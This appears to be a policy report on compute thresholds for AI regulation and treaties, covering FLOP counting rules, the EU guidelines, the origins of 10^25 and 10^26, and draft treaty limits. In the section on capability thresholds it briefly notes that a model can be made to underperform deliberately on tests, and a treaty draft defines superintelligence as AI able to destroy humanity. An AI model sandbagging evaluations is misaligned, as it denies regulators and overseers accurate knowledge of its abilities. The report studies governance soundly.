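American export controls on supercomputers failed more gradually. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more changes, 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap uncontrolled machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. The government kept this measure until 2006, years after it had stopped serving the purpose of the controls.

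*The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that compute thresholds will soon cover both too much and too little. They will cover too little as methods improve, but the claim that they will cover too much is weaker. Cheaper chips let more developers cross the threshold, but, as Heim and Koessler point out, they don't make the models above it safer. The threshold covers too much only if it was also meant to spare small developers, or if people have learned that the models above it are harmless or how to defend against them.

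Its proposed remedies include stating a rule's purpose in the text, reviewing the rule regularly and giving an agency the power to update it quickly. A statement of purpose would have strengthened an American complaint about the Soviet missile, though it wouldn't have forced Moscow to agree. Reviews are more useful if they can change the threshold, which under a treaty requires some form of consent from the parties.

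### Other definitions a treaty could use

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that existing rules for frontier AI mostly agree on what developers must do but disagree on what to govern. They disagree partly because each definition suits a different purpose.

Capability thresholds suit a treaty that controls the release of models or, like the September Call, would have states meet when a model reaches a dangerous level. They don't suit a treaty that controls training, because forecasts of test results made before training are unreliable. The parties would also have to agree on the tests. Heim and Koessler say this is difficult because small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, a failed test doesn't prove that an ability is absent, and a company can deliberately make a model underperform. Checking a result may require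 access to the model. A treaty could reduce these difficulties by using a compute threshold to decide which models to test and a capability threshold to decide what happens next.

Some researchers favour "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in efficiency. If a new method needs a quarter of the operations to match an older model, each operation counts as four. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because there is no agreed way to measure performance and because publishing the figures could reveal a company's technical progress.

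A treaty about company conduct, such as protecting models from theft or reporting accidents, could specify which developers it covers instead of which models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The test could be revenue, which some US state laws already use, or research spending. A covered company's duties would extend to its unreleased and distilled models, and nobody would need to count the operations used to train each one. But a small firm with a dangerous model would not be covered. Revenue is a particularly bad test for a treaty between states, because a military laboratory may have none. A research spending test would cover such a laboratory, if the other side could trust its accounts.

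Hardware thresholds apply to chips or to clusters of chips connected to work together. They suit a treaty meant to detect secret training or limit how quickly a state could begin it. The 2023 US order required companies to report clusters above a certain speed, regardless of what they were used for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes reports on how data centres are used, with an international agency monitoring the national systems. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can count the operations those chips have already performed. A hardware limit also restricts inference, which runs on the same chips.

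A limit on cluster size slows training but doesn't rule it out. A run of 10^26 operations that takes 58 days on 20,000 chips would take about 580 days on 2,000. A hardware count also doesn't show whether chips are used for training or for serving customers. Improving methods are a problem for it too, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls them the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

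To slow AI development without banning any particular model, a treaty could limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a method for this on 17 November. Each company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, with details such as the type of chip, the user and the data. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents (the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip), and classify the work using AI and human reviewers. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. These are the categories, with the shares from an example disclosure:

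| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | Training stronger models, producing data for them, experiments to improve methods | 64% |
| Serving customers | Running models for outside users | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Outside use that later helps to train models | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitoring for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% |
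| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, racks not yet in use | 7% |

The company's own use of its models, such as coding agents and evaluations, is split by whether it significantly improves capability. In the example slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute (apparently the sum of the 64% and the 2%) to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%.

This avoids several of the objections to a training threshold. Distillation, reasoning training and the production of synthetic data all count as capabilities work, however the company divides them between runs. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capability as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for work that greatly improves capability. An auditor inside one country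 might be able to apply that standard, but two rival governments would probably disagree about borderline projects, much as they would about which models are frontier.

Limiting the share of compute that a company uses for capabilities work also doesn't limit the total amount. Suppose a company has the equivalent of one million H100 chips and cuts the share used for capabilities work from 66% to 20%, or from 660,000 chips to 200,000. If it later expands to 3.3 million chips, 20% is 660,000 again. A treaty that used this method to slow development would also have to limit the growth in chips, or lower the permitted share as companies expanded.

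## Counting training compute

A treaty with a compute threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. Engineers can calculate a training run's total from the model's design or from the chips they used, and the two results usually agree to within a factor of two. The total can vary more depending on which computation is counted, since failed experiments, machine-written text, other models and later rounds of training may all have contributed to the final model.

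### Counting from the model's design

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, then works backward through it to find how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the backward pass takes about four. This gives a short formula:

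training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because the company reported both inputs. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only part of it and only about 37 billion parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty defined the formula using "parameters" instead of "active parameters", the estimate would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times as much and well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

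The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the step in which the model relates the tokens of a text to one another. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed calculation 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The gap would grow if developers trained mainly on very long texts.

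### Counting from the chips

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations per second that a chip can perform in theory, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models (2025) give the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 as 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s, the cluster limit in one treaty proposal, therefore have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At full utilisation, they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation the run would take about five years.

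An outsider may find utilisation hard to establish. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language model training. An inspector who knew only that a company had used 10,000 H100s for 100 days could estimate the total at anywhere from 1.7 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^25 operations.

A treaty that limits hardware also has to compare different chips, usually by converting them to H100-equivalents. The simplest conversion divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100. The Commission assumes 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the A100, the H100's predecessor. At that speed, an A100 counts as 0.30 of an H100, and a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow about 53 A100s. But these speeds are for 16-bit numbers. The H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. If the treaty compared each chip's fastest floating-point mode, an A100 would count as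 only 0.15 of an H100, and the limit would allow about 105 of them. The treaty therefore has to state which precision to use. Peak speed also doesn't reflect a chip's memory or its connections to other chips, both of which affect how useful it is for training.

H100-hours measure chip use over time. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours.

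### Using one method to check the other

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At 40% of the H100's peak speed, these chips would need about 47 days to perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If an inspector found that the cluster had been busy for six months, DeepSeek would have to explain how it had used the cluster for the rest of that time.

For 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean (the square root of the two figures multiplied together). Their annex, however, recommends the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. A treaty would have to specify which mean to use, because the choice can determine whether a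 model falls above or below a threshold. If the two estimates were 7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be just above 10^26 and the harmonic mean just below it.

Rival states would probably prefer to calculate training compute from chip use, because this reveals less about the model. Each exemption for a kind of computation would make the total a slightly fairer measure of capability but harder to check, because inspectors would also need details of the training method, which companies guard closely. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against exempting specific techniques.

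### The European Commission's guidelines

The most detailed official counting rule is an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" computation used in training, which, according to an explanatory recital, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning before deployment. The Commission considered a complete list of what to count impossible because methods change too fast, so developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

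For models without systemic risk, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The Commission uses a threshold of 10^23 operations to help decide whether a model is "general-purpose", provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). To justify the final figure, the Commission examined eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters. One with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 operations, while one with 3.8 billion used only 7.5 × 10^22 because its developer trained it on far less text.

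A developer should estimate its total before the main pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it calculated the figure. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep counting throughout the model's development. It may use either estimation method, as long as it judges the result accurate to within 30%.

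A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. A treaty that banned runs above a threshold would have to settle who gets the benefit of the doubt.

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The counting rules do not appear to have changed in 2026. On 1 May 2026, the Commission's official page still listed only the July 2025 text. A 30 July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the same 10^23 criterion, and the July date looks like the original one with the wrong year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that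 the Commission hadn't committed to one.

### What belongs to the run

Number precision is the easiest question. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and each halving typically doubles their speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues agree, because at the same number of operations a 32-bit model performs only marginally better than a 16-bit one. However, some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Based on the energy saved, Erben and colleagues calculate that the 6 in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for such models. A treaty that counted only "floating-point" operations might miss much of these models' training compute.

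The Commission does not count experiments whose only benefit is what the engineers learn from them, or safety tests and other evaluations of the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* instead recommends counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the final system, partly because narrower rules are easier to game. The Commission's approach makes sense for estimating what one model can do, since a failed experiment adds nothing to the parameters of its successor. But a treaty meant to prevent dangerous models should also apply its threshold to the compute total of each abandoned run, because the company may still have the model and someone could resume its training.

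The experts and the Commission disagree about synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written. Under the guidelines, the computation used to generate it counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes rejected material, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that could also be used to train other models. They compare it to an ordinary dataset and doubt that an auditor could establish which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer discarded. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation, which supports counting it. The Commission's rule is closer to the law but, read literally, lets a developer reduce its total by publishing the data.

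For distillation, the EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, while *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would include it. The teacher's outputs are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them presumably counts if they stay private. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher, 10^24 to generate training data with it, and 5 × 10^24 to train a small student on that data. The student's total is 6 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, even if it has much of the teacher's ability. Counting the teacher's training would raise the total to about 2.1 × 10^26, but it would also put every other student of that teacher over the threshold, including very weak ones.

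Reinforcement learning raises a similar question because the model learns from its own written attempts at a task. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, or about 2 × parameters × tokens. The guidelines do not mention this text, but the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and fit the rule on private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them apparently counts. The compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts does not count.

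Erben and colleagues reach the same answer on the generated text because they count any computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They apply this rule to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on the result. A count limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

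Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters. The Commission says to include the compute that went into the combined parameters, but it doesn't say whether to count a shared base model twice. Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, makes two specialised versions with 10^25 more each, and merges them. Counting the base model once, as Erben and colleagues recommend, gives 7 × 10^25, while counting it twice gives 1.2 × 10^26. If a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten existing models of 10^25 operations each, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's total, 10^25, rather than the sum of 10^26. They concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that anyone had.

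A run can also use chips at several sites. The guidelines have no special rule for this, but the general rule implies adding together the compute from every site, since each contributes to the same model. Finding all the sites is the harder problem if a developer divides its work among several cloud companies.

If several companies develop a model together, the European Commission usually holds the group's coordinator responsible, because EU duties fall on whoever puts a model on the EU market. A treaty on training can't rely on a sale or release to identify the responsible party. It could instead require each state to report its share of any joint run, however small. Otherwise, two states that each hosted 6 × 10^25 operations could both claim to be below a 10^26 threshold.

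### The one-third test for modified models

If a developer continues training its own model, even after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the total. Another company that modifies the model becomes legally responsible as the provider of the modified version only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that threshold would be 2 × 10^25.

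If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold instead, which makes the limit a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. In the example, the limit would fall from 2 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24, so a company has good reason to ask the original developer for that figure.

The European Commission chose a fraction because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would be easier to cross with a large model. It expects few modifications to reach a third at present, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. A company that crosses the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and assess and reduce risk. Its technical documentation needs to cover only its own changes.

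The one-third test can leave a model above 10^25 operations with nobody obliged to report it. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added only 31% of the original compute. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the final model would have used 1.9 times the original compute, and the guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifications. The Commission could still act in both cases, because the test is only indicative and the Commission can designate models itself. A treaty without a similar authority would do better to apply its threshold to a model's cumulative training compute and require developers to pass on the running total with the model.

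### A hypothetical run near 10^26

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses reinforcement learning, spending 2 × 10^25 operations on updating the parameters and another 2 × 10^25 on generating the text for those updates. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the model generated about three tokens for each one used in an update. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, was used after pre-training, and developers have since expanded this kind of training.

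| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| All parameter updates | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| All parameter updates and the generated text | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

All three totals exceed the EU's 10^25, so the question matters only under a threshold of 10^26, such as those in some US state laws. The Commission's general rule would apparently give 1.1 × 10^26. The two questions that Erben and colleagues ask would give the same total, because the generated text depends on the model's current state. However, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. Generating the text accounts for 18% of that total, so the company could leave out the item that puts it over the threshold.

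A treaty could define training compute in one sentence to include all compute a model uses to generate text for its own training. Checking compliance would be harder, because chips do much the same work when generating training text as when answering customers. A company close to the threshold could record some of its reinforcement learning as customer queries, and records of chip use alone might not reveal this. Inspectors would need to see how the text was used, or the treaty could require companies to run training and customer queries on separate chips.

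## How lawmakers arrived at 10^25 and 10^26

President Biden put 10^26 in an executive order on 30 October 2023. EU negotiators replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in their own draft shortly before reaching a deal on 8 December. Neither legal text explains why its number was chosen, so readers have to piece the reasons together from drafts, press reports and later official statements.

Companies and researchers proposed compute thresholds before governments took up the idea. Pistillo and colleagues note that in May 2023 OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of "resources like compute", as a starting point for governing superintelligence. The same month, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, suggested a number. It said that one simple approach would be to cover any foundation model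 trained with more than a certain amount of computation, "for example 10^26 FLOP".

### The US executive order

Biden's order set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model they trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Executive orders usually instruct officials. *The AI Executive Order*, an alert the law firm Morrison Foerster published the following month, called this one noteworthy because it also placed duties directly on companies.

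An early forum post that reproduced part of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, equated 10^26 operations with about 28 million H100-hours, or $50 million. That assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40% utilisation and the same hourly price, the run would cost about $125 million.

No official account of who in the White House chose 10^26, or why, appears to exist. The nearest thing to a documented reason is an Associated Press article from the following year, KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024). According to the article, the people who wrote such rules admitted that the number was an imperfect starting point. They wanted to distinguish the best models of the day from a next generation that might be more powerful. The order also treated the number as temporary. (The article gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per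 second, a speed that would take about a hundred billion H100s. A treaty that made the same slip would regulate nothing.)

Anderljung and colleagues published the number less than four months before the White House used it. The timing is consistent with the White House having taken it from their paper, but it shows only that the number was already in circulation.

The lower threshold for biology, 10^23, is even harder to explain. Heim and Koessler later estimated that biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, which would imply a threshold of 10^24.

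President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The first released model to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, which came out that February, according to Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. No model on the market had therefore crossed the order's main threshold while it was in force. Companies may still have filed reports under it, because the reporting duty applied to models in development.

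### The EU negotiations

For most of the EU AI Act's passage, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had a compute threshold in its position. Parliament wanted duties for all foundation models, while the Council wanted rules for general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses. Compute entered the debate late, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written soon after the deal.

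On 28 November 2023 the Spanish government, which then chaired the Council, sent the other member states a compromise draft (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It created a class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and set two numerical tests for it. The draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users there. Meeting either test would bring the model under stricter rules.

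The draft gives no reason for 10^26, but it defines a floating-point operation in the same words as Biden's order, including "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". The drafters almost certainly worked from the order, or from another text that had copied it, and probably took the number from the same source.

France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish approach, as Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported before the ambassadors met on 1 December. France and Germany argued that regulating general-purpose AI would put their own developers at a competitive disadvantage, according to Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act*. Despite their opposition, by 7 December a leaked Spanish draft had lowered the threshold tenfold to 10^25, which would cover more companies.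 The draft also made the number of business users one of several factors the Commission could consider, rather than an automatic test. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* says the negotiators had debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26.

The European Commission explained, in a question-and-answer page published after the deal, that the Act sets its initial threshold at 10^25 "to capture the most advanced models". This fits the text, since both the November draft and the final Act define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. With a threshold of 10^26, the presumption would have missed every model on the market, and lowering it to 10^25 brought in GPT-4.

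That explains why 10^26 was a poor fit for the EU's definition, but not why the negotiators chose 10^25 instead of, say, 5 × 10^24. They may have wanted a power of ten. They may also have lowered the compute threshold in exchange for dropping the automatic test based on business users, though the drafts alone can't confirm this.

The result drew complaints from both directions. The law professor Hacker (2023) wrote on 9 December that 10^25 was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) recommended stricter binding duties from 10^24. It calculated that even Parliament's heaviest proposed requirements would cost only 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model using between 10^24 and 10^26 operations. In contrast, the German AI industry association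 KI Bundesverband (2023) objected to using compute at all when models were becoming smaller, and complained that negotiators had "tightened" the threshold in the final talks.

### How the EU presumption works

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. After notifying the Commission, the developer can argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties still apply. According to one of the Act's recitals, compute is the trigger because developers plan and allocate it before training begins. That reason would apply equally well to a threshold of 10^24 or 10^26.

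The November draft already included the right to rebut the presumption. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* compares this right to the one in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which lets large technology companies contest their designation as "gatekeepers". The paper suggests that lawmakers included the right because they knew so little about the systemic risks of these models.

This procedure makes an imprecise number easier to defend, because the developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The American state laws include no such power of designation, as Sexton points out, so it matters much more that their number is right. A treaty that adopted 10^25 without the procedure would lack the EU's means of correcting for the number's imprecision.

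### How the American wording spread

State legislators copied Biden's threshold, so it outlasted his order. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in the order. Legislators later added a second condition, that the computation cost more than $100 million, and extended the bill to versions of these models that developers had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

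California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up could therefore train a model that meets the law's definition of a frontier model and still be exempt from much of what the law requires.

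New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum compute cost of $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the cost minimum and the distillation provision and adopted California's language, including the $500 million revenue test. According to Maldonado, Illinois SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also match California's definition.

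| Text | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequences | None for models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can designate | Law |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties | Law |
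| New York RAISE Act, original | 10^26 | Compute cost of $100 million; covered distilled models | Amended in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | California's language | Law |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | California's language | House draft |

The EU Act counts only floating-point operations, while the American texts also count integer operations, meaning arithmetic on whole numbers. The word "integer" in the American texts shows that they share a common source. The difference hardly matters for current models, but the American wording would be harder to avoid if developers moved to training methods that use simpler arithmetic.

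When states copy a threshold, companies can make one calculation for several of them. But to get this benefit, New York gave up its rule on distilled models, which a compute threshold can miss. The three legislatures that use 10^26 also didn't reach it independently, so their agreement gives a negotiator weaker evidence for the number than three separate judgments would.

### Whether the numbers have a technical basis

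Maldonado says "there is no strong technical basis" for the American and European definitions, and notes that no model on the market had crossed 10^26 when Biden's order introduced it. Hooker had already written that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. In the Associated Press article, Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, said the measure had emerged in "good faith" but was becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to the limit itself, asking what would happen if 10^26 were the size of model needed to cure cancer.

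Wiener replied that the threshold was deliberately set above existing models. He said developers had already tested the released models for highly hazardous capabilities, and 10^26 was a clear way to exempt many models that evidence showed couldn't cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, accepted that the thresholds didn't capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but he considered that a poor argument for doing nothing.

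Nobody has published a calculation showing that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, and Wiener didn't claim to have one. His argument requires only a threshold somewhat above the models that people have already tested, so a round number works as well as any other. That argument held for SB 1047 in 2024, when no publicly available model met the threshold. But by the time SB 53 became law, Grok 3 had been out for months, so the same number no longer separated familiar models from untested ones. A treaty that adopted 10^26 today would need a different justification.

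### How many models exceed each threshold

In June 2025 Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations, the first of which was GPT-4. Eighteen months earlier, Hacker could think of three or four. Rijo was still citing Epoch AI's count in October 2026, though the true number must be higher by now. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the following months.

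The best figures for 10^26 are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above it by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado cites the same group's projection of roughly 30 by 2027. For the EU threshold, Sexton gives a projection of 357 models by 2030. If these projections are about right, the American threshold will cover far more models at the end of the decade than the European one did in 2025.

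All of these counts are approximate. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, and in those cases Epoch AI estimates it from a model's benchmark scores, so a company that had found a much more efficient training method could appear on the list without having crossed the threshold. The counts also leave out models that companies keep for internal use.

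## The thresholds proposed for an AI treaty

Researchers and campaigners have drafted AI treaties with exact compute thresholds. The strictest draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and the most lenient would ban only those above 10^27, a thousandfold difference. No government has adopted any of these drafts.

### The published drafts

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on verification and leave the threshold open, and the other four give figures for it.

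*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest compute threshold for a ban. It contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article, and was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The highest ban thresholds are in *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The fourth proposal is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest.

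| Draft | Ban on training above | Lighter duties above | Hardware and speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 (safeguards) | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 (approval and monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 (licence) | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s); licence above 10^17 (about 100) |
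| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 | 10^25 (registration) | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s when running a model (about 100,000 H100s); extra checks on clusters above 10^18 (about 1,000) |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. But in their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 only as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals cite, and they describe it as an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and may know that his co-authors intended a ban, but the wording is weak evidence for one.

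Koopmanschap and Barten also describe Aguirre's lower threshold as a licensing rule, but Keep the Future Human proposes only that companies operating in the United States register runs above 10^25 in a government database, as a domestic step before any treaty. Aguirre offers 10^27 as an example of a limit and would leave the binding figure to a new international agency and the signatory states.

The totals aren't fully comparable either, because the drafts count compute differently. Aguirre includes the compute used to train the teacher of a distilled model, which the EU guidelines exclude, so his threshold is somewhat stricter than it looks. Scher and colleagues include every process that adjusts a model's parameters, including large searches for good training settings, and count low-precision operations in full. Miotti defined FLOP in 2023 as 32-bit operations. Developers mostly train with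 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading his ban would not have counted most of the computation it was meant to limit.

### Why the bans differ a thousandfold

The threshold serves different purposes in different drafts. In Aguirre's plan, it is a backstop to several other rules. Keep the Future Human sorts AI systems by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose system was strong in all three would need a government to approve its safety plan before training, and would have to make a convincing case that the system was safe before release. It would also be liable for any harm the system caused. The ban at 10^27 is an additional rule for models so large that Aguirre wouldn't trust the other rules to contain them.

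MIRI's draft is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence altogether, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No one would survive a test that showed a model met this definition, so the draft uses compute thresholds to make it operational. Under Article II, states must assume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. By contrast, developers can contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk. MIRI's draft allows exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars, but developers must obtain them in advance.

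The drafters also disagree about how close the danger is. In early 2025, a ban at 10^27 left companies room to train larger models, since Grok 3, the first released model above 10^26, had just come out. If the largest runs kept growing about fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported, they would have reached 10^27 by late 2026, so that room may now be gone. When MIRI proposed a threshold of 10^24, the leading models were already far above it.

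Miotti put his name to both the lowest and the highest of these thresholds, a ban at 10^24 in 2023 and one at 10^27 two years later. Better training methods make a given amount of compute more dangerous, so they can't explain the increase, but politics might. The 2023 draft banned developing, possessing or using models above its threshold, and GPT-4 had already passed 10^25. Read literally, the draft would have made the United States withdraw a product with millions of users.

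### How MIRI chose its numbers

MIRI has explained its figures in more detail than any other group. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that capability thresholds would be preferable, but that tests come only after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model. It therefore calls for a compute threshold that allows the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Setting the threshold too low would deprive people of a great deal of useful technology, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

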